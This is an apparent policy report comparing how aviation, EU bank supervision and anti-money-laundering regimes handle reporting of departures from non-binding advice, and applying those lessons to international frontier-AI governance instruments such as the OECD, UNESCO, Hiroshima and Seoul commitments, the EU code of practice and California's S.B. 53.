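By 2024, 188 of ICAO's 193 member states (97%) had notified differences through its electronic system. This figure doesn't show how complete the filings are, because a state that filed once, soon after the system opened in 2011, would count the same as one that updates its entries after every amendment. ICAO's slides list shortages of money, staff and training among the obstacles to regular updates. According to an earlier paper for ICAO's Assembly, the meeting of all its members, the organisation's own instructions didn't explain well enough how to report a difference.

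Finding the differences can take a lot of work because a government has to compare each standard with its own laws, which may belong to several departments. In July 2025, officials from 15 European states attended a workshop on this problem and on how to keep evidence for ICAO's auditors, according to the European Civil Aviation Conference's *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025). European aviation authorities are probably better staffed than most, so failures to report elsewhere are unlikely to all be deliberate.

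The number of differences a state files is also a poor guide to how safe it is, because a state that conscientiously reports differences of detail may appear less safe than one that has never checked its laws. An EU legal text on EU Monitor describes an ICAO amendment on private flying that defined two terms the EU's regulation did not, although the EU used them with the same meaning. The amendment also required a special approval for electronic flight bags, the devices that replace paper charts and manuals in the cockpit, and EU rules did not. The EU concluded that its member states would have to notify differences.

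### Aviation: who checks, and what follows

Since 1999 ICAO has audited how well states oversee aviation safety. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains that auditors work through standard questions in eight areas, including pilot licensing and accident investigation. They record a deficiency whenever they can't obtain enough evidence that the state complies, so a state gains nothing by leaving a question unanswered. An expert review for ICAO counted eight questions about how states notify ICAO of differences from its standards, so the audits cover how states report departures as well as how they oversee safety.

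A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors. In a paper for its 2025 Assembly, ICAO (2025) put the global average at 67.71% at the end of 2024. States did worst on investigating accidents (56.05%) and on resolving safety problems they already knew about (57.14%). ICAO put the average at 68.18% at the end of 2021, but its audit report for 2022–24 gives 68.67% instead of 67.71%, so it isn't clear whether the average fell or rose slightly. States on average still failed about a third of the questions 25 years after the audits began.

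This doesn't mean that states concealed a third of their departures, because auditors ask about inspectors, training and equipment as well as national rules. Some of their questions rest only on recommended practices or guidance. The expert review objected to these questions because states find it hard to justify spending money on something that ICAO calls optional, and it warned against using the audits to "require" recommended practices. An audit can therefore pressure states to follow advice even when they have no legal duty to follow it or to explain why they don't.

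ICAO names the states that have significant safety concerns, its most serious safety findings. It identified 11 of these between 2022 and 2024, and five concerns were resolved. Nine remained open at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the DRC, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. One of the nine dated from 2018, so states don't always fix a concern quickly after being named.

For airport and airline security, ICAO posts its most serious findings on a secure portal instead of publishing them. During the same three years, states resolved 17 preliminary concerns before ICAO posted them, and ICAO confirmed ten concerns. If the two groups don't overlap, states resolved 17 of 27 (63%) before they reached the portal. This suggests that governments will act to avoid embarrassment in front of other governments, even when the public can't see the findings. But the 17 may have been easier to fix, or states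 may have fixed them anyway once an auditor pointed them out.

States can delay their audits. They asked to postpone about 30% of the security audits planned for 2022–24, often too late for ICAO to arrange an audit elsewhere. ICAO depends on states' cooperation, and in its paper it could only urge them not to request delays without a compelling reason.

Other governments can impose stronger sanctions. The Chicago Convention requires states to recognise each other's aircraft and crew certificates only if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. The United States rates foreign aviation authorities against those standards. Airlines from a country with a failing rating can keep their existing services to American airports but can't add new ones. The United States downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its top rating in September 2023. The European Union bans airlines that it considers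 unsafe. Such restrictions put a government under pressure from its own airlines as well as from ICAO.

Market access does not depend on Article 38. The United States makes its own assessment, so Mexico could not have avoided the downgrade by filing a difference or by keeping quiet. ICAO's audits may still help importers of air services decide where to look, since ICAO regularly exchanges information about its monitoring with the United States, the European Commission and the EU's aviation safety agency. A state that fixes a problem may therefore be responding to the audit, to the threat of losing routes, or to both.

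### European bank supervisors must answer yes or no

The European Banking Authority (EBA) is an EU agency that writes guidelines for banks and for the national authorities that supervise them. Two sister agencies do the same for insurance and for securities markets. The guidelines aren't binding, but under the regulation behind them, national authorities and banks "must make every effort to comply" (EBA 2024).

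According to the EBA, a national authority has two months after a guideline appears in all the EU's official languages to say whether it complies or intends to comply, and to give its reasons if not. The EBA then publishes a table of the answers. Under the standard wording of its guidelines, as in EBA (2019), it will treat an authority that misses the deadline as non-compliant. Authorities must also report any later change in their compliance.

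Under the IHR, a state that reports nothing looks the same as one that complies. The EBA publicly treats an EU supervisor that doesn't respond as non-compliant, so the supervisor gains nothing by staying silent instead of openly refusing. This rule works because the EBA asks a known group of authorities the same question at the same time. It would be harder to apply to border closures, which states adopt on different days and in forms nobody can list in advance.

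But supervisors can also answer "intends to comply", and that answer can stay in the table for years. EBA's *Guidelines compliance table* (2025), on how banks report their funding plans, was last updated in February 2025 and still lists the National Bank of Belgium as intending to comply by 31 December 2020. EBA's *Guidelines compliance table* (2020), on bank lending, still listed Belgium and the Czech Republic as intending to comply by June 2021 when the agency updated it in February 2022. The tables don't show whether the two central banks adopted the guidelines on time and forgot to send the new form, or never adopted them.

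An answer of "complies" is also hard to interpret. In July 2020, 11 months before the lending guidelines applied, Bulgaria's central bank declared that it complied with them. Its answer could have been honest if it had already written the guidelines into its own rules, but nobody could yet have known whether Bulgarian banks would lend more carefully. The EBA's *Guidelines compliance table* (2016) dates Belgium's "yes" on the guidelines for sales staff pay to February 2019, 13 months after they took effect.

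Some supervisors give more detail on their own websites. Austria's Financial Market Authority (FMA) marks individual guidelines as "fully compliant" or "intends to comply" on its *EBA Guidelines* page. For one 2026 guideline, on the independence of supervisors and their conflicts of interest, the FMA says it will comply once the necessary legislation or regulation is complete. This explanation is useful because it shows that the delay is in lawmaking, which the supervisor doesn't control. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, publishes the dates of its answers in *Compliance with guidelines and recommendations*. Anyone can compare such lists with the EBA's tables.

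None of this checks whether a supervisor's answer is true. A supervisor could adopt a guideline in a circular, tell the EBA that it complies, and never ask a bank about it. The EBA also organises peer reviews, in which supervisors examine each other's work, and these are a better way to find such cases than a table of supervisors' own answers. But the reviews cover only selected subjects, unlike the duty to answer, which applies to every guideline.

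Even honest answers of "complies" wouldn't show that the guidelines had much influence. The heads of the national authorities sit on the board that adopts the guidelines, and they are unlikely to vote for many rules they don't mean to apply. Downs and colleagues had the same doubt about high compliance with treaties. Outsiders can learn more about how demanding a guideline is from a refusal, or from a long delay followed by a new law.

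### Money laundering: outsiders write the report

In 1989 the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which issues non-binding recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It asks countries, for example, to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Most countries have agreed to be evaluated against the recommendations, as members of FATF or through regional bodies modelled on it.

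FATF sends evaluators to check whether a state follows its standards, rather than relying on the state to report departures. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes the procedure. A team of about five experts in law, finance and policing, volunteered by other countries, studies the country's documents and visits it for about ten working days. The country has to show that its system meets the standards and works in practice. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the team's report at a plenary meeting. The country can argue with the evaluators, but the plenary has the final say on what the report contains.

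FATF publishes two lists three times a year. The grey list names countries with serious weaknesses that they have promised to fix, and the black list names those that have made too little progress or won't cooperate. FATF does not tell banks to stop dealing with grey-listed countries. In a talk published by UCLA, the political scientist Julia Morse said that these countries still face slower payments and higher costs, because global banks use the list to decide how to treat them. She calls this unofficial market enforcement.

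### Do banks react to the list?

The strongest evidence that duties to report departures work better in aviation and finance comes from a recent study by Lagarda and Verastegui of 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had put on the grey list. They compared each country's financial flows around the time of its listing with an estimate of what the flows would otherwise have been, using a statistical method that picks control variables from a large set, including interest rates, commodity prices and global appetite for risk. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Outflows changed less, and the estimates for them were less stable.

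Countries are listed because their controls are weak, and weak controls might put off foreign banks even without the list. Lagarda and Verastegui therefore also looked for a sudden change when FATF published its decision. Most of what the evaluators found would have been known or suspected by then, so a sudden fall would suggest that the list itself mattered. Lagarda and Verastegui found a fall of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Their explanation is that many banks use automated systems that raise a country's risk rating only after FATF's official statement. Much of their data is quarterly, so other events in the same three months could have contributed, but an unrelated shock is unlikely to have hit many different countries just as each was listed.

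Earlier studies also found effects. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows when a country is gray-listed. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research on monthly payment messages between banks, which found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer.

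Other studies found little or no effect. Of those in Lagarda and Verastegui's review, one covered 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007, and another covered 126 countries with yearly data. Lagarda and Verastegui argue that yearly figures can hide a sudden change and that banks may adjust before the official date, which makes the later fall look smaller. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because they also cite work in which the estimates changed with the sample of countries and the definition of listing. There is also a practical reason to doubt very large effects. Banks can buy detailed reports on individual customers, and they consult many other lists, so they may learn little from FATF's opinion of a whole country.

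Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital, so the list is a weaker threat to a country that is rich or needs little foreign money. After FATF removed a country from the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back. A government that knows this has a good reason to avoid being listed, but less reason to get off the list quickly once it is on it.

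### Laws on paper

A fall in bank flows shows the economic harm of being listed, but not whether the country did anything about money laundering. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that the list significantly increased the number of states that had made financing terrorism a crime. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the aviation or banking filings, because it concerns a change in national law rather than a state's description of itself.

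The result may not apply to advice in general. The UN Security Council had required all states to criminalise terrorist financing in 2001, so FATF was pressing governments to meet an existing obligation under international law. Listing might have less effect when a recommendation is not backed by a treaty or resolution.

Governments may also have acted more because they feared being listed than because listing had hurt them. A finance minister who believes that listing will frighten off investors has a reason to pass a law, whether or not investors would leave. The dispute over bank flows is therefore less damaging to Morse's finding about laws than it may seem, although governments would presumably stop fearing the list in time if listing never did any harm.

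The more serious objection is that laws are easier to pass than to enforce. Suppose a country makes it a crime to finance terrorism but has only two investigators who can analyse bank records. It would satisfy an evaluator who checks only the statute book, but little would change for people who want to move money. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2025 argument by Azinge-Egbiri and others that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while harming their economies. In *Do Things Fall Apart?*, Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024) question the common assumption that FATF's evaluations and sanctions are infallible and raise compliance, and note that there is little research on the politics and biases of listing.

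FATF has responded by putting more weight on whether a country's system works, a central part of the round of evaluations that began in late 2025 and will take almost six years. But effectiveness is harder to judge than the text of a law, and an evaluator has about two weeks in the country to do it. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern financial flows through formal channels and do not show that listing reduces crime. Some of the missing money may have moved to informal transfer services or cryptocurrencies, which authorities find harder to trace.

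### How much depends on reporting, and how much on sanctions?

The three systems differ most in who supplies the information and what can happen afterwards.

| | Aviation | EU bank supervision | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the text | Standards bind unless a state notifies a difference; recommended practices don't bind | Guidelines don't bind, but authorities must make every effort to comply | Recommendations don't bind |
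| What a state or authority sends | Differences from standards | An answer on every guideline, with reasons for a refusal | Evidence for its evaluators |
| Who checks | ICAO's auditors | Other supervisors, on selected subjects | Experts from other countries |
| Who sees the result | Other states; the public for the worst safety findings | Anyone | Anyone |
| What silence means | Unclear until an audit, then a deficiency | Non-compliance | The country hasn't proved its case |
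| What can follow | Loss of new routes or a ban on airlines | A public record of refusal | Listing, and more cautious banks |

The EU system comes closest to a duty to explain with no sanction beyond publicity. It gets clear answers, but we can't tell from the tables how many are true. FATF is nearly the opposite. It has well-documented consequences and doesn't rely on states to report their own departures, so any success it has had is weak evidence for a duty to explain. Aviation combines a duty to report with audits and lost business, and every state faces all three, so it is hard to find a comparison that isolates the effect of any one.

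Reporting, checking and sanctions may also have no fixed shares of the effect, because they can depend on one another. The earlier model of a government's choice shows why if we add the option of falsely claiming to comply. As before, the government gains 5 by departing from the advice, loses 8 if others know that it has departed, and can recover three-quarters of that loss with a good explanation, though it loses 1 preparing it. Silence counts as non-compliance, as under the EU rule, so a government that stays silent loses the full 8. A government that falsely claims to comply loses the full 8 if someone exposes it and nothing otherwise.

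| Loss from a known departure | Chance of exposing a false claim | Cost of explaining | Cost of a false claim | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 3 | 0.8 | Departs and claims to comply |
| 8 | 40% | 3 | 3.2 | Departs and explains |
| 40 | 10% | 11 | 4 | Departs and claims to comply |
| 40 | 40% | 11 | 16 | Follows the advice |

When checks are weak and the loss is small, the government files a false report. Better checks make the report honest, but the government still departs. Raising the loss to 40, perhaps because banks or trading partners will react, doesn't help if the government can probably lie without being caught. It follows the advice only when the loss is large and a false report is likely to be detected. The numbers are invented, and in the third row a slightly better chance of detection would be enough to make the government comply. At 15%, the expected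 loss from a false report would be 6, which is more than the government gains by departing.

The first row fairly describes the risk in the EBA's tables, where an authority that claims to comply faces only an occasional peer review. ICAO's audits make false or missing reports easier to discover, and a state with an important airline may also have a lot to lose. FATF reaches the last row in a different way, by asking evaluators to establish the facts and leaving much of the punishment to banks.

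For its first 11 years, FATF relied on peer review and had no public list of offenders. Its member governments introduced one in 2000 and have revised the procedure several times since. They evidently concluded that peer review wasn't enough, although they were no better able than later researchers to tell how much it had achieved by itself.

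## What guidance and reporting already exist for AI, and what have they produced?

No international instrument on AI requires a state to explain a specific departure from its advice. Governments report on the existing recommendations every few years or when they choose to, and companies volunteer most of the reporting about frontier AI. Researchers have graded these companies many times, but mainly on their published documents, so the grades reflect what companies write more than how they deploy AI systems.

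### The OECD's principles

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2019 and has since revised it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* reports that all 38 OECD members and eight other countries have signed it. China, which hosts several frontier developers, has not signed, but it belongs to the G20, whose AI principles follow the OECD's.

The Recommendation leaves each government to decide what companies on its territory must do. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a lawyers' guide to AI rules, notes that the Recommendation does not explicitly govern compliance or oversight. A government could claim to follow the transparency principle by passing a law, publishing a leaflet or paying for a university course, and the OECD would have no agreed test for rejecting the claim.

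The OECD has reviewed the national measures reported to its online policy observatory by May 2023, including AI strategies, expert advisory groups and regulations. But governments may have adopted many of these measures for reasons other than the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Canada, for example, published a national AI strategy in 2017, two years before the OECD adopted the Recommendation.

*The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026) offers governments a way to measure their AI capabilities and track their progress in implementing the Recommendation. A country with many researchers and data centres may do well on an index of its "AI ecosystem" even if its government has done little about safety, so a rising score would be poor evidence that the country is following the Recommendation.

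### UNESCO's reports and readiness assessments

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021 with the support of 193 countries. Governments apply it voluntarily, but UNESCO's constitution requires members to report what they have done about the organization's recommendations. Like the IHR, this arrangement combines non-binding advice with a binding duty to report, although UNESCO's members report at fixed intervals instead of when they depart from the advice. A UNESCO working document from the drafting stage uses softer wording, saying that members "will be invited" to report, generally every four years.

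Reporting every four years is slow for AI. A government that reported in early November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would next report in November 2026. It is hard to tell from public sources how many governments have sent these reports.

UNESCO gives more publicity to its readiness assessments, in which officials and outside experts examine a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, said that UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries, mostly in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, and that efforts to implement the Recommendation were still at an early stage. Laotian Times' *Laos Develops National AI Strategy Guided by UNESCO Ethics Framework* (2026) reported that 77 countries were using the assessments by January 2026.

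Laos is one of them. Its assessment took a year and found uneven access to technology, limited skills and gaps in research. When UNESCO published the results in January 2026, the government announced that the findings would guide its forthcoming national AI strategy. This fits the idea that advice works best when officials lack information and want it. But the strategy did not yet exist, so nobody could compare it with the advice.

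India's assessment drew on consultations with more than 600 people. It recommended a national study of AI risks, a database of AI failures and a review of gaps in the law, according to Hindustan Times' *UNESCO report urges India to review AI risks, environmental impact*. The top official in India's IT ministry called the assessment a "report card" and said the government could still adjust its plans. India had recently told social media companies to label AI-generated content and to remove unlawful material within three hours, down from 36. The government adopted these rules before UNESCO released its findings, so counting new Indian rules since 2021 could overstate UNESCO's influence.

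*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes the assessments as a diagnostic process, not a fixed rubric for comparing policies. This may make governments more willing to admit weaknesses, but it also makes it harder to see which governments have followed the Recommendation.

The United States, which hosts most of the leading AI developers, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. After that, it will have no duty to report to UNESCO on AI.

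### What the UN panel and the Global Dialogue can recommend

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. Seven countries, including the United States, took part in all of them. The report proposed a scientific panel that would report every year on AI's capabilities and risks, and could issue extra reports when a new risk emerged. It also proposed a twice-yearly policy dialogue, open to every state, where governments could, among other things, voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that their own agencies had struggled to handle.

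The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, but limited what they can do. The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it covers only civilian uses of AI. The panel can therefore tell governments that a safeguard often fails, but it can't advise them to delay a release until the developer has fixed the safeguard.

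In a brief published in November 2026, the panel found that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. A health ministry considering a chatbot in such a language would want to know this. But the panel gave no advice, so the ministry would have to decide for itself whether to wait, and it would have no recommendation to depart from.

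The boundary between evidence and advice is not perfectly clear. The Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) reported in July that the panel had proposed a shared framework for responsible AI development. The proposal is a kind of advice, but it is too general to tell whether a particular government has followed it.

About 170 states attended the first Global Dialogue, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, and the next will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Dialogue meets once a year, half as often as the experts had proposed. Its co-chairs write a non-binding summary, and states have no duty to report to the Dialogue between meetings.

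One AI treaty would go further, because it would bind its parties and require them to report periodically on how they carry it out. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. By March 2026 the European Union and 18 countries had signed, but *What Does AI Success Look Like?* notes that none had ratified it, so it did not yet bind anyone.

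### The Hiroshima reports

In 2023 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima AI Process. It then asked the OECD for ways to monitor whether developers applied the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire in 2024 and launched it in February 2025. The questionnaire's seven parts cover subjects such as how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

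Few organisations have reported. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, counts 19 in the first group, in April 2025. By 4 May 2026 there were 25, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft reported early, but Meta and xAI were missing from the OECD's first list. Most of the organisations that reported were not frontier developers, so the total is a poor measure of how many frontier developers take part.

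The OECD encourages organisations to update their reports every year but can't require it. A company that reported once in April 2025 still counts as a participant, even if it has since replaced every system it described.

The reports were also hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, reported that an OECD analysis had found wide variation between them, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found that the questionnaire's flexibility allowed very different organisations to take part but made their reports harder to compare. They also concluded that companies benefited from documenting their own practices, and the Japanese ministry says that participants reported several internal benefits. This is the learning effect that Creamer and Simmons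 describe for human rights reports. But the evidence comes from organisations that chose to take part, and they probably expected the exercise to be worthwhile.

The OECD (2026) launched a second version in May to attract more small and medium-sized companies. *Unmitigated?* (2026) calls it an improvement but points out that the OECD still doesn't ask organisations which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. If a company writes that it tests every system before release, readers can't tell whether the tests cover help with biological weapons or only offensive language. If the company had to list each risk alongside its safeguard, readers could see which risks had none. *Unmitigated?* suggests that companies rarely volunteer this information. Of the world's 100 largest companies, 71 publicly reported at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but they seldom connected the measure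 to a specific risk.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for including reports in its next review. That review could show whether the new version has made the answers easier to compare, but not whether they are true, because nobody checks them. The OECD also warns that taking part does not count as complying with any other rules.

### The Seoul promises

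At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework explains how a developer will look for dangerous capabilities in its systems and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Twenty companies eventually signed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank.

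Most of the best-known developers met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks or published them around the time of the Seoul summit, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before Paris. xAI released a draft on time and said it would revise it within three months, but the revision took six. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found 12 published frameworks to assess, which is 60% of the number of signatories.

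This promise is unusually easy to check because it has a deadline and calls for a public document. Three of the companies published their frameworks within about a week of each other just before Paris, which suggests that the deadline had an effect. Some of these companies might have published a framework eventually without it, but the timing would be hard to explain.

The companies' safety frameworks were weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and they scored between 8% and 35%. The criteria cover what a framework contains, so a high score does not mean that a company behaves well. Microsoft, for example, received 75% for having a strong "speak-up culture" because a passage in its framework says that employees can report concerns anonymously and are protected from retaliation. Better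 evidence would be whether employees have used this channel and what happened to those who did.

Someone has to look inside a company to find out whether it follows its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses how outside reviewers could do this. They might grade each process on a scale. In capability forecasting, for example, the lowest grade would go to a company that forecasts only occasionally, and the highest to one that forecasts consistently and uses the results in management decisions. But a company could keep the findings private or not disclose the review at all. Its managers might still learn a lot from the review, but an international body that relied on published information would learn nothing from it.

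### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Among other things, they promised to test their systems before release and to protect their model weights, the numbers a system learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. The companies had no duty to report what they did, so *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) broke the commitments into specific criteria and searched for public evidence that each company had met them.

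OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of protection, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, but they could let an auditor confirm that it exists.

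Some of the commitments were so loose that a high score on them means little. For instance, companies agreed "generally" to advance AI safety research, and the researchers gave credit if a company produced such research or built tools for it. Most large AI developers were already doing this, so Downs and colleagues would call the commitment shallow.

The study also has no comparison group, so readers cannot tell from a company's score whether it published its safety tests because of its promise to the White House or because its customers asked.

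### What companies disclose when researchers ask

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) sought more information by inviting developers to write a report addressing 100 indicators within four weeks, with up to two more weeks on request. Seven companies agreed. For the rest, the researchers searched websites, technical papers and regulatory filings themselves. Participating companies can gather facts from several internal teams and decide to release some of them for the first time, so part of any gap between the two groups may be due to the method. Companies with more to hide may also have been less willing to take part.

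The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed the indicators, so the drop doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. But it is also no evidence that repeated scoring by outsiders steadily improves disclosure.

Outside the AI industry, few companies claim to follow any particular guidance. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* describes a study of 2,972 companies, of which 43.7% said publicly that they had an AI strategy or guidelines but only 13% claimed to adhere to a formal governance framework. The framework cited most often was a law, the EU's AI Act. Just over half of that 13% named it, or about 7% of all the companies. In Hersey's account of the Hiroshima reports, companies answering questions about a voluntary code also emphasised EU legislation as an influence on their policies.

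### The EU's code has a law behind it

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act, a binding law, applies to all developers that sell such systems in the EU. Signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Developers that don't sign must use other adequate means to show the European Commission that they comply.

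OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's refusal was lawful, but the company must still comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission was due to gain the power in August 2026 to fine developers for serious breaches, up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

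Among the arrangements for AI, this is the nearest to a duty to explain. The code is optional, but a company that rejects it has to justify what it does instead. The Commission judges that justification against binding law and can punish a company whose alternative isn't good enough, whereas WHO can only ask a state to reconsider. In terms of the earlier model of a government's choice, the EU has made silence a bad option and limited the credit a company can get for a poor explanation.

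The code covers more than most of the American rules that CSIS compares with it. American state bills on frontier AI focus on catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or damage of more than $1 billion. The EU code also covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation. Its signatories must report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the incident's severity.

It is too early to say how much the code has changed deployment. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as deadlines in European and American law approached. Meta did this without signing the code, which suggests that the laws mattered more than the signature. But the institute found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because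 they sometimes lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### Companies can rewrite their own promises

WHO writes the advice that states follow or depart from, but an AI company writes its own safety framework and can later change it. A developer can delete a promised safeguard from its framework before releasing a system without it, and an auditor who then compares the company's conduct with the revised framework will find no departure.

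According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have weakened their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years, and no outside standard stopped them. ARI is an American advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, so it has a reason to stress these failures. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In April 2025, OpenAI had said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protections.

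A company can revise a commitment without retreating from it, because developers learn more about their systems and a test that seemed useful in 2023 may be pointless by 2026. But both of these changes made a company's restraint depend on what its competitors do, and a promise of restraint is most valuable to everyone else when the company is under competitive pressure.

California has partly dealt with this problem by law. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (S.B. 53) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. That is a small sum for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but a developer can't lawfully depart from its framework without changing the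 text and publishing its reasons.

The law does not regulate the quality of the framework. CSIS observes that American states have passed moderate bills that resemble existing industry practice, while more demanding bills have failed. California's legislature removed a requirement for outside audits before it passed S.B. 53. Under that law, developers need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators, and they can lawfully answer that they used none. Illinois has since made outside evaluation mandatory.

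The federal government took a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. NDTV Profit reported that the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". An external auditor could find departures that a company would rather not disclose, and none of the 2023 commitments provided for that. After three months, it is too early to tell whether the companies will appoint auditors with real access or publish the auditors' findings.

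### Which of these require an explanation?

The table orders the main instruments from those that require no regular reports to those with a legal duty to report.

| Instrument | Who reports | What they report | Must anyone explain a departure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | Nothing | No |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody | Nothing regular | No |
| OECD Recommendation | Governments | National measures, without a fixed test | No |
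| Seoul commitments | Companies | A safety framework | No |
| Hiroshima code | Companies that volunteer | Answers to a questionnaire, ideally each year | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Governments | Action taken, about every four years | No |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | Safety frameworks, reports on systems, serious incidents | Those that don't sign must show another way to comply |
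| California's S.B. 53 | Large developers | Safety frameworks, serious incidents | Reasons for material changes to a framework |

In the two cases where a company must explain itself, a government with power over the company demands the explanation, which concerns documents and general methods more than single releases. If a developer kept its framework unchanged but released one system early without a promised test, it would be breaking its framework under S.B. 53, but the law would not require it to announce and explain the departure in advance. A rule like WHO's 48-hour rule would cover that release.

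No instrument calls for a government to explain why it allowed a release. A host state could knowingly let a developer on its territory ignore the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima code and its own framework without having to report to any other country.

There is correspondingly little evidence about how companies behave. The Future of Life Institute compared what leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public with how their companies do business and which laws they support, and concluded that stated commitments don't reliably show what companies do in practice. The institute is a critic of the industry, but its comparison is one of the few that use evidence beyond the companies' own documents.

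Some deployment decisions changed in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model. CSIS reports that the model's apparent ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider reviewing powerful systems before release. In June, according to ARI, the administration effectively restricted deployment of Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Neither CSIS nor ARI credits an international recommendation or a reporting scheme with any of these decisions. Anthropic and the administration acted on what they had learned about particular systems. The schemes in the table would at most have required a written account afterwards.

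## What would a duty to explain look like for frontier AI deployment?

A duty to explain for frontier AI would require a host state to tell an international body when it allows a deployment on looser terms than the body advises, and explain why. For some deployments, the state would have to give notice beforehand because they can't be undone. Five proposals for international AI governance contain many of the necessary parts, but none centres on combining non-binding advice with a binding duty to explain departures from it.

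### What the proposals borrow

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two bodies that could guide states. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. It might share the IPCC's aim of being "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive". If so, it would give no advice, like the UN's scientific panel. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor whether they did. It is closer than the Commission to a source of optional advice, because its influence would depend on states choosing to adopt its standards.

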